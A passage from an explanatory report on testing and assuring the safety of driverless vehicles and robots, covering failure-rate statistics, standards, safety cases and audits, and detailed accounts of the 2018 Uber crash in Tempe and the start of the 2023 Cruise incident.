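where θ₁ is the chance of failure in the first group of scenarios, w₁ is the share of real driving situations that belong to that group, and so on. Suppose a car fails once in every 100 encounters with a loose horse, and one situation in a million involves a loose horse. This adds one failure per 100 million situations. If the car also fails in one of every 10,000 lane changes, and one situation in 100 is a lane change, that adds 100 times as many. Engineers who fixed the horse problem and were pleased with themselves would have made the car barely any safer.

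Such misplaced effort is common in software. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Their own analysis shows that neither staged scenarios nor ordinary driving is always better at finding faults that matter. Suppose testers divide their effort equally among 100 groups of scenarios, giving each 1% of the tests. A fault that occurs only with loose horses then gets far more testing than it would in ordinary driving. Following the car ahead might make up 30% of driving, so a fault there gets only one-thirtieth of the testing it would get on the road.

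Ordinary driving also includes situations that nobody thought to write down. A team may have scenarios for pedestrians, cyclists and reflections in shop windows, but none for two people carrying a large mirror across the street. A search algorithm will not find this case either, because it can only vary quantities already in the simulator.

### Does the simulator match the road?

A car that avoids every simulated pedestrian may still hit a real one if the simulator models wet brakes or low sun incorrectly. Zhao and colleagues propose checking whether the simulator gives about the same failure rate as the road. In their illustration, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but the data support only 83% confidence. Running another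 2,000 simulations raises this to 91%. The simulator passes only after the engineers improve it and it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%).

The check works best for frequent events. If the failure is rare, the road sample will probably contain none, and a simulator that never produces the failure will appear to match it. The rates can also be similar when the causes differ, for example if the real car misjudges cyclists and the simulated one misjudges lorries. Failing the check is therefore good evidence against a simulator, but passing it is much weaker evidence in its favour.

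### How many clean miles are enough?

Statistics can turn a record without failures into a limit on the failure rate. Suppose a machine fails with the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent of each other. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the upper limit, look for the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

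n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were above this limit, the machine would complete all n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. This is different from saying that the machine has a 95% chance of being safe.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no worse. The required distance grows as human drivers become safer. The US rate rose to 1.38 in 2021 and then fell, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road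 safety regulator. At the 2024 rate of 1.19, the fleet would need about 252 million miles, and at the 2025 rate of 1.10, about 273 million. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would require about 294 million miles, although the rate is usually lower in the first half of the year than in the second.

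Kalra and Paddock also used the 2013 rates for reported injuries and reported crashes:

| | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show a rate no worse, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the car really is 20% better and that the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. A larger fleet could finish sooner, but a fleet that size would probably already be carrying passengers, so the evidence would come after release. A single death during the test would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the required distance to roughly 430 million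 miles at the 2025 fatality rate.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that companies cannot establish safety by test driving alone. They are clearly right about deaths. Crashes and injuries are common enough to measure, but a low crash rate does not guarantee a low death rate, because a car might avoid most minor collisions and still fail to see pedestrians at night.

### A separate count for each principle

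Miles driven are the wrong measure of how reliably a car follows many principles. Driving tests whether a car stops for stopped school buses only when it meets one. By the 3/n rule, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If a car meets a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles, this takes 30 million miles. A company could truthfully advertise five million miles without injuring a child even if its cars had met only 500 stopped school buses, too few to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 200.

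Averages can hide failures in the same way. Suppose a robot passes 3,000 pedestrians safely, of whom 30 use wheelchairs. The company can conclude that the overall failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but only that the rate for wheelchair users is below about 1 in 10. To show that the robot meets a principle of safety for everyone, the company needs enough encounters with each group the robot might treat differently. Staging encounters on a test track is a reasonable way to get them.

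The encounters must also differ from each other. If a car passes the same bus at the same corner 3,000 times, the company learns little about buses in fog. Tests in real traffic are never perfectly independent, because cars on one wet evening share the same weather and software faults. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) points out that assessors cannot be certain that tests are independent, and offers a way to include this doubt in the calculation. A simple precaution is to treat 3,000 as a minimum.

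### What an update does to the evidence

The 3/n rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the trials, but a software update can change it. An update that makes a car brake earlier for cyclists may also make it brake for shadows. Testers then can't use the miles driven before the update to estimate the updated car's failure rate.

Engineers have long used an old product's record to support claims about its replacement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that engineers typically did this for mechanical equipment and that software brings new difficulties. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests to use the same software version that the claim covers. It considers reusing data from earlier versions probably infeasible for machine-learned components, because nobody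 can explain well enough what has changed inside them.

If the fleet of 100 cars described above received an update every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. Under the strict view, even if no one died, those miles could only show that the death rate was below about 164 per 100 million miles, roughly 150 times the human average.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculate how much of the old evidence still counts under a less strict approach. They use Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with an assessor's confidence before the tests. Because that confidence is hard to state exactly, their method needs only a few figures for it, and they make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those figures.

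In their example, an assessor is already 90% confident that version A of a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple and well-verified safety system backs up the learned software. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95% confident that version A is at least as safe as people. With only 10% confidence at the start, this would take 476 million miles. The company then releases version B, and the further miles it needs depend on how confident the assessor is that B is no worse than A:

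| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of 1% requires 19 million miles of driving. With a doubt of 20%, version B needs more miles than version A did. This seems absurd, but it happens because the assessor had strong independent grounds for trusting A and knows only that B is probably no worse. If the company can provide equally strong grounds for trusting B directly, for instance by verifying its safety system again, it may do better to assess B from scratch.

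After a software update, a company can rerun many proofs and simulated scenarios overnight, then focus its limited road testing on whatever the update was most likely to disturb. This favours small updates with a clear purpose, and a separate safety system that changes rarely.

| Method | Claim it can support | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A model of the system never breaks a stated rule | Bad rules, and sensors or surroundings that differ from the model |
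| Runtime monitor | A simple controller takes over when the monitor detects a specified danger | Dangers it does not detect, and places where stopping is unsafe |
| Scenario testing | The machine coped with the situations that testers chose | Situations nobody imagined, and errors in the simulator |
| Statistics | The failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence, after n clean trials | Very rare failures, and changes to the software or conditions |

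## What do standards, safety cases and quality assurance add?

Companies have to work out which claim about a machine each test result supports, whether the result applies to the version on sale, and what to do if the result is bad. They do this through quality assurance, a system of planned reviews, tests, audits and records. Standards describe what quality assurance should cover, and a safety case is an argument, based on the results, that the machine is safe enough to release.

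### One requirement from hazard to release

Suppose the maker of the household robot that carries hot drinks wants to stop it from ever pressing too hard on a person. (This example uses invented numbers.) In a hazard analysis, the engineers find that the arm could trap someone's hand against a worktop, which might bruise a healthy adult but break a frail person's finger. They write a requirement that the arm never press on anyone with more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag of potatoes.

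The designers cover the arm in soft padding and fit a sensor that stops it when the force reaches 20 newtons. The arm takes a moment to stop, so the force keeps rising. Its peak is no higher than

F = F₀ + k·v·t

Here F₀ is the force that triggers the stop (20 N), k is the stiffness of the padding (10 N for each millimetre it compresses), v is the arm's speed (250 mm/s) and t is the time the arm takes to stop (0.01 s). The peak force is therefore 20 + 25 = 45 N, just within the limit.

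Testers press the arm against a force gauge 500 times in different positions. One reading, taken with the arm at full stretch, is 58 newtons. They record a defect, and the engineers find that the sensor reads too low in that position. After the repair, the testers repeat all 500 presses because the repair could have made the sensor less accurate in another position.

Months later, a different team wants to save computing power by checking the sensor less often. This would double the stopping time to 0.02 seconds and raise the peak force to 70 newtons. The team may not have thought about trapped hands, but the company keeps traceability records, which link each requirement to the hazard behind it, the design features that satisfy it and the tests that check it. The records list the stopping time under the force requirement, so the company retests the robot on the force gauge with the proposed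 change, and it fails.

Someone now has to decide whether to reject the change, halve the arm's speed (which would bring the peak force back to 45 newtons) or release the robot anyway. The company needs a person or committee with the authority to stop the release, ideally with no bonus tied to the launch date.

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a similar process for driverless lorries. Only tested and approved changes go into the software. When a requirement passes its tests, the company closes the matching claim in its safety case. When one fails, the company must resolve or reduce the risk unless its Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, accepts it. The board can also ask for more work before it signs off a release. A failed test therefore does not by itself stop a launch, and the people who decide are executives of a company that wants to launch. Some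 power to accept risks is unavoidable, however, because no complex machine meets every requirement perfectly.

Torc, another developer of driverless lorries, says designing and testing software should ideally produce the safety records too. This is sensible, because engineers who reconstruct the records just before a launch will be tempted to write whatever is required for the launch.

### What the main standards cover

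| Standard | Applies to | Main demand | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Find and control hazards that faults in electrical and electronic systems could cause | Harm when nothing is faulty |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Find situations in which a fault-free system, or foreseeable misuse of it, could cause harm | Faults |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, especially driverless vehicles | Make a safety case, have it independently assessed and keep it up to date | A pass mark for driving |
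| ISO 10218 (2025 revision) | Industrial robots | Design and install the robot safely, including for work close to people | Risks from a robot that moves around |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care and other service robots | Protect people from physical hazards | Industrial workplaces |

The two ISO standards for road vehicles complement each other by covering different causes of danger. ISO 26262 applies to faults, such as a broken camera cable that prevents the car from detecting a cyclist. Engineers rate each hazard a fault could cause by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it, and a worse rating brings stricter requirements. ISO 21448 applies when the car fails to detect the cyclist without a fault, for example because low sun dazzles a working camera.

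ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle can handle them safely. Aurora's example of a known danger is icy roads, which its lorries avoid. An unknown danger might be an oversized load of wind turbine blades, if no developer had thought of one. Aurora also expects its software to steer safely around a helicopter that lands on the motorway, although nobody trained it to detect aircraft. Engineers aim to discover unknown dangers and then fix or avoid them, but they cannot count how many remain.

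In July 2026 the robotaxi company Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because their software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes (NHTSA, 2026). One had driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). A search for broken parts would not have revealed this problem, because the defect was in what the software could recognise.

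UL 4600, a standard from UL Standards & Engagement, lists what a safety case must address but leaves the company to choose its methods and justify its targets. This flexibility suits new technology, but two companies can both follow the standard and accept quite different risks.

ISO 13482 is the closest match for the household robot, but ISO 10218 is more helpful on contact forces. The website Humanoid Liability reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 absorbed an earlier document with force and pressure limits for robots that work alongside people. Those limits are for adult workers, so a company could not safely assume that they protect a toddler.

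Most standards are voluntary. Governments can still spread their use by making compliance a condition of procurement contracts (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018, *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*).

### Robots that fall over when switched off

A humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts power to them could make it collapse onto the person who pressed the button. The existing industrial standards do not deal with this problem. BSI notes that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively.

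A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap but is unfinished. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft under consultation, the stage it had reached by June 2026. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) confirms that international standards for humanoids were still in development in December. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, dates the start of work to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which points to publication in about mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, also lists a planned European version.

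Even the finished standard will not cover humanoids in homes. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and refers makers of other robots to standards such as ISO 13482. A home humanoid raises problems of balance, emotional influence and untrained users. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather, of the standards body ASTM, warns that existing standards overlook all three.

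Companies are already moving ahead with humanoid robots. Robotics & Automation News cites a forecast of more than 50,000 humanoid shipments in 2026. In September, Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work near people without barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot can stop or sit down to avoid a collision, but legged humanoids remain less predictable and more dangerous near people than wheeled ones.

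Agility's robots have logged over 65,000 hours of operation. Even if they had injured nobody in that time, the 3/n rule would only rule out an injury rate above about one per 22,000 hours, or one per roughly eleven years of full-time work. The earlier models also had to work behind barriers, so their record is weak evidence of how safe Digit 5 is without barriers.

China's plans do extend to homes. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report for the news agency Xinhua that the industry ministry began consulting in December on a proposal for a compulsory standard on the ethical design of humanoids. Such robots would have to keep reminding people that they are robots, ask for confirmation before intimate physical contact and have a one-touch control that turns off their emotional mode. The standard would also forbid designs that induce emotional dependence. A tester could check the control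 in seconds, but checking for emotional dependence would require a definition of it and probably months of observation. The ministry is also consulting on eight other compulsory standards, including ones for electrical and mechanical safety. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the ministry had proposed in August to formulate at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028.

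Research may not supply everything these standards need. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards, cybersecurity, or social and ethical questions.

### A safety case and its weakest assumption

A safety case has three basic parts: a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. The household robot's force requirement could have this one:

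- **Claim:** In normal household use, the arm will not press on anyone with more than 50 newtons.
- **Argument:** The arm begins to stop at 20 newtons, and the force can rise by at most another 25 before it comes to rest.
- **Evidence:** None of the 500 gauge readings exceeded 45 newtons, timing records show that the arm always stopped within 0.01 seconds, and the supplier measured the stiffness of the padding.
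- **Assumption:** The padding stays as soft as it was in the tests.

Suppose that two years of steam and cleaning fluid make the padding three times as stiff. The force now rises by 75 newtons instead of 25 before the arm stops, and peaks at 95 newtons, almost twice the limit. The evidence is still accurate, but only for new robots. Another 5,000 tests on new robots would have made the safety case look stronger without making anyone safer.

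Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. Leveson would rather analysts tried to show that the system is unsafe.

The best-known example is the British military Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it generally assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for decades, so they treated the work largely as paperwork.

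Supporters of safety cases reply that an explicit argument at least gives critics something to challenge. One remedy is independent review, in which outsiders look for an assumption that would invalidate the case if it were wrong. But the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had not checked the work properly. Independence helps only if the reviewer has the time, access and incentive to find problems.

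Another remedy is to keep testing the case after release. Aurora tracks safety performance indicators, measurements that may reveal rising risk before anyone gets hurt. Braking hard once may be good driving, but the company investigates if the rate of hard braking rises. The robot's maker could similarly record the peak force of every contact. If the average rose from 30 to 40 newtons as the robots aged, engineers would have reason to inspect the padding while contacts were still within the limit. This seems the stronger remedy, because nobody has to guess which assumption is false. But it works only for dangers that give warning, and customers may be the first to encounter a new one.

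### Published cases and outside audits

Driverless-car and lorry companies have begun to publish parts of their safety cases and to pay for outside reviews. Waymo (2025) published the twelve criteria it uses to decide whether its driving system is ready for release, and described how it governs that decision. The testing company TÜV SÜD then audited Waymo's safety-case programme. Waymo (2025) reports that the auditors examined its policies, interviewed staff to check that they applied them, and confirmed that the programme followed an industry consortium's guidance and met ISO 15026-2, a standard for safety cases and similar arguments. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo has a sound process and uses it, but it does not establish that every claim the process produced is true, such as a claim about how the cars behave near school buses.

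Aurora began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 after completing its safety case, according to *Aurora begins commercial driverless trucking in Texas* (Awan, 2025). In early 2026 it hired the safety company Edge Case for a three-month audit. Edge Case reviewed the structure of the whole case and chose a sample of claims to examine in detail. It concluded that the case was well structured and that evidence supported the claims. Edge Case disclosed in its announcement that Aurora's chief executive sits on its board, though he has no part in selecting projects or reviewing reports. The disclosure is welcome, but an audit by a company with no such connection would be more convincing.

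Auditing a sample of claims can also miss faulty ones, and the announcement gives no sample size. If one claim in 100 rested on a false assumption and the auditors examined 60 claims at random, they would have about a 55% chance of missing every faulty one. Auditors can improve on random sampling by choosing the claims that would do the most harm if they were false.

Zoox (2026) has published its framework but not an outside audit of it. Before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations, the company estimates how many miles its robotaxis would drive per collision, injury and death, and compares the results with targets based on human driving. The estimates combine risks from the driving software, the vehicle and remote staff. Zoox says its cars must be "significantly safer" than human drivers, but The Next Web points out that the company does not define "significantly"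 or give its current figures.

The estimates depend heavily on simulation. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) quotes a Zoox vice president as saying that 3 million miles of real driving gave the company quite high confidence in its predictions. That may be enough to check predictions about common collisions, but 3 million miles without a death would only show that the death rate is below 100 per 100 million miles, a limit about 90 times the American average for 2025.

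Adding risks together could also let better lane changing make up for worse behaviour near fire engines, the same weakness as in the example of the van that squeezed past the cyclist. Zoox accepts that its main measure is not enough for rare situations, so it keeps a separate set of simulated emergencies in which the car must do at least as well as a competent human driver. Despite using both, Zoox released software with the smoke defect in April 2026.

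### Ethical governance and the robot's flight recorder

All these procedures depend on employees who are willing to report bad news and managers who are willing to hear it. Winfield and Jirotka propose five "pillars" for organisations that claim to act ethically:

1. Publish a code of conduct, and give employees a way to raise concerns, in confidence if necessary.
2. Train everyone in ethics and responsible innovation.
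3. Practise responsible innovation, which includes involving the public, assessing the ethical risks of every new product (BS 8611 offers a method) and acting on the findings.
4. Be open about how the organisation governs itself, for instance by publishing the membership of its ethics board.
5. Really value ethical governance, rather than using it as a smokescreen.

In 2018, Winfield and Jirotka found little evidence that organisations had put their principles into practice. The published safety frameworks partly meet Winfield and Jirotka's fourth pillar of ethical governance, transparency, at least for crashes. Winfield and Jirotka admit that the fifth, valuing ethical governance, is hard to prove. One useful measure would be how many releases a company has delayed because an employee raised a concern.

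They also want the machines themselves to be transparent. IEEE 7001, which was a draft when they wrote but has since been published, defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for several groups, including users, certifiers and accident investigators. For users, level 1 requires clear information about how the robot behaves, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3 the user can ask why the robot just did something, and at level 4 what it would do in a given situation. At level 5 the robot explains its behaviour continuously and adapts its explanations to the user. These levels are easy to test, but a fluent explanation may still be wrong, especially if a language model writes it afterwards.

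Accident investigators need more reliable information, so Winfield and Jirotka propose an "ethical black box" that continuously records a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states. Each kind of robot would have an industry-wide specification for its recorder, and certifiers would check the recorders against it. The two researchers later tried prototypes in staged robot accidents as part of a project called RoboTIPS.

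There is more public evidence that companies use recorders in vehicles than that they use IEEE's transparency levels. Aurora's lorries store sensor data, the driving system's state and vehicle performance, and protect the data in a crash so that the company can reconstruct what happened. But Aurora controls this record and gives it to government agencies when the law requires. A common specification would let outside investigators know in advance what every maker's recorder contains.

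A household robot needs a recorder just as much. If its arm injured someone, the data might show that the arm began to stop when the force reached 20 newtons and took 0.01 seconds to stop, as designed, but that the force still rose to 95 newtons. An investigator could then rule out the sensor and the software and examine the padding.

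## How did safety measures fail at Uber and Cruise?

Experimental cars record far more data than household robots do, so investigators could reconstruct two crashes in detail. In March 2018, a car that Uber's self-driving unit was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco. In each case, a feature meant to prevent dangerous driving worked as designed and made the outcome worse.

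### What the Uber car detected

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The most complete account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame. It gives this sequence, from the car's own data:

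| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected a "vehicle" outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Relabelled it an unknown object and treated it as stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Relabelled it a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Relabelled it a bicycle |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Predicted that the bicycle would continue along the next lane |
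| 1.5 | 43.8 | Relabelled it an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Relabelled it a bicycle, now fully in the car's path, and registered an emergency |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengaged as the operator turned the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away, which was far enough to stop, but the software failed to predict where she would go. It based its predictions on an object's recent positions and on a typical goal for that kind of object, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along the lane. Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. A single position gives no direction of travel, so the software kept losing the evidence that she was walking towards the car's path.

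Even labelling the person correctly as a pedestrian would have helped only if the software had kept that label. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, and it could predict that one of them would cross only after tracking the person continuously as a pedestrian. Its requirements did not cover jaywalking, although Uber knew that it happened. The company trained its operators with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones.

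Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but that total does not show how often they had encountered someone crossing the road between junctions at night.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber had set two limits on the system's braking. The car could slow down by no more than 7 m/s², and its braking could build up by no more than 5 m/s² every second. Engineers call this rate of build-up "jerk" and would write the limit as 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than either limit allowed, the software treated the situation as an emergency and followed three steps:

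1. It suppressed braking for one second, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this second, but received no alert.
2. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, it then braked as hard as they allowed.
3. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. That was a reasonable concern. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months. In 25 of these, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB did not report that false alarms were to blame.

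The third step is much harder to defend. The car would brake hard for a person it could barely avoid hitting, but only gently for someone a metre closer. The design gave no value to slowing the car before an unavoidable collision, whereas a rulebook can include a score for the energy of the impact.

An idealised calculation shows roughly how much the limits mattered. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began, and was travelling at 19.3 m/s (43 mph). If a car brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d from a starting speed v₀, its final speed is

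v = √(v₀² − 2·a·d)

With immediate braking at 7 m/s², this gives √(372.5 − 312.2), which is about 7.8 m/s, or 17 mph.

Under the jerk limit, braking starts at zero and reaches 5·t after t seconds, so the speed falls only to v₀ − 2.5·t². The car covers the 22.3 metres in about 1.23 seconds and arrives at 15.5 m/s, or 35 mph. The same method gives results for two other cases:

| Braking | Calculated impact speed |
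|---|---|
| At 7 m/s² immediately | 17 mph |
| Building up at 20 m/s³ to 7 m/s² | 23 mph |
| Building up at 5 m/s³, the limit at the time | 35 mph |
| At 7 m/s² immediately after the one-second delay | 37 mph |
| Actual crash | 39 mph |

These figures assume perfect brakes and don't account for the car having already begun to slow slightly for an upcoming right turn. They also leave out Herzberg's movement, although a slower car would have given her more time to walk clear.

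The one-second delay is the most notorious part of the design, but removing it alone would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to 35 mph. With deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted strength, and the car had only 1.2 seconds. Because a car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, it has about four-fifths as much energy at 35 mph as at 39 mph, but only about a fifth as much at 17 mph.

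Limits on abrupt braking make sense in ordinary driving, where they protect passengers and the people in the car behind. In an emergency, however, a limit chosen for a smooth ride can prevent the car from braking effectively. Emergency braking therefore needs its own limits, and engineers have to test the delay before braking, its strength and how quickly it builds up together.

The 7 m/s² cap on braking also mattered, because stopping within 22.3 metres required about 8.4 m/s². Police tests found that the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road, so immediate full braking would in theory have stopped it with 1.6 metres to spare. A delay of a tenth of a second in the brakes would have used up that margin, so full braking with 1.2 seconds left had a good chance of making the crash slower but only a slim chance of preventing it.

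### The backup that Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with a system that could warn the driver about pedestrians and brake for them. This system switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two technical reasons for this. Their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

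Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the system's stated range for pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

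The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. In some respects, Uber's sophisticated system was worse at avoiding collisions than the ordinary Volvo system it displaced. Technical obstacles had kept the two systems from running together, but Uber and Volvo removed them within nine months of the crash by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and agreeing which system would have priority. They could presumably have done this before the car went onto public roads.

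### From two operators to one

With Volvo's system off and its own braking restricted, Uber relied on the operator in the emergencies its software could not handle. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for more than 26 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the collision.

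Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to a single operator. Uber said that a new tablet had made recording simpler, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. But the operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a pedestrian or object if the operator watched television.

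Uber prohibited phone use and had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even these few checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. It therefore had evidence before the crash that the rule was not working reliably, yet it had already removed the second person.

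Research on other kinds of automation had also shown that people are poor at watching for rare failures, and that they watch less carefully as the machine becomes more reliable. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The maxim "ought implies can" counts against a design that depended on one person staying alert for hours while almost nothing went wrong, though it does not excuse watching television.

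### The board's findings and Uber's changes

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The board then named three contributing failures at Uber:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of the operators
- a lack of adequate measures against the tendency to stop paying attention to automation

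The board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in the field. Uber applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically and did not test the operator even after the crash. The board found no sign that drugs or fatigue had affected her, but took the lack of testing as evidence that Uber did not consistently enforce its own rules.

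The probable cause finding also lists two factors outside the company. Herzberg crossed the road outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

Beginning with the operator is defensible, even though Uber had removed so many other protections, because an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death. But the company's failures are more useful to know about when trying to prevent another death, because any large group of operators will include some who become distracted, and the system has to cope with them.

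Press reports in 2018, including in the *New York Times* and *Business Insider*, described pressure on Uber's engineers to prepare a smooth demonstration ride for the company's new chief executive. This would help explain the braking limits, but the board did not mention schedule pressure in any of its 19 findings.

Uber suspended testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, after making these changes:

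- The software kept an object's earlier positions when it changed the label, and allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked even when it could only make a crash less severe. The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on.
- Each car carried two people again, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.
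- Operators received more training, and could spend no more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat.
- A separate safety department, under experienced managers, took over training and operational safety. Any employee could ask for testing to stop.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. This is encouraging, but tests at 25 mph on one short loop cannot show what would happen at 45 mph. Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. This shows that Uber had fixed the known fault, but its engineers had studied the crash for six months and should have been able to pass a test based on it.

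In letters that December, the NTSB (2019) urged Uber to finish building a formal safety management system, and urged Arizona to have experts review companies' plans before allowing tests. Uber expected to complete its system by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, the lorry developer.

### A safe manoeuvre with a person under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman at about 22 mph as she crossed a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise taxi, and the Nissan's driver fled. The taxi hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. It then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph.

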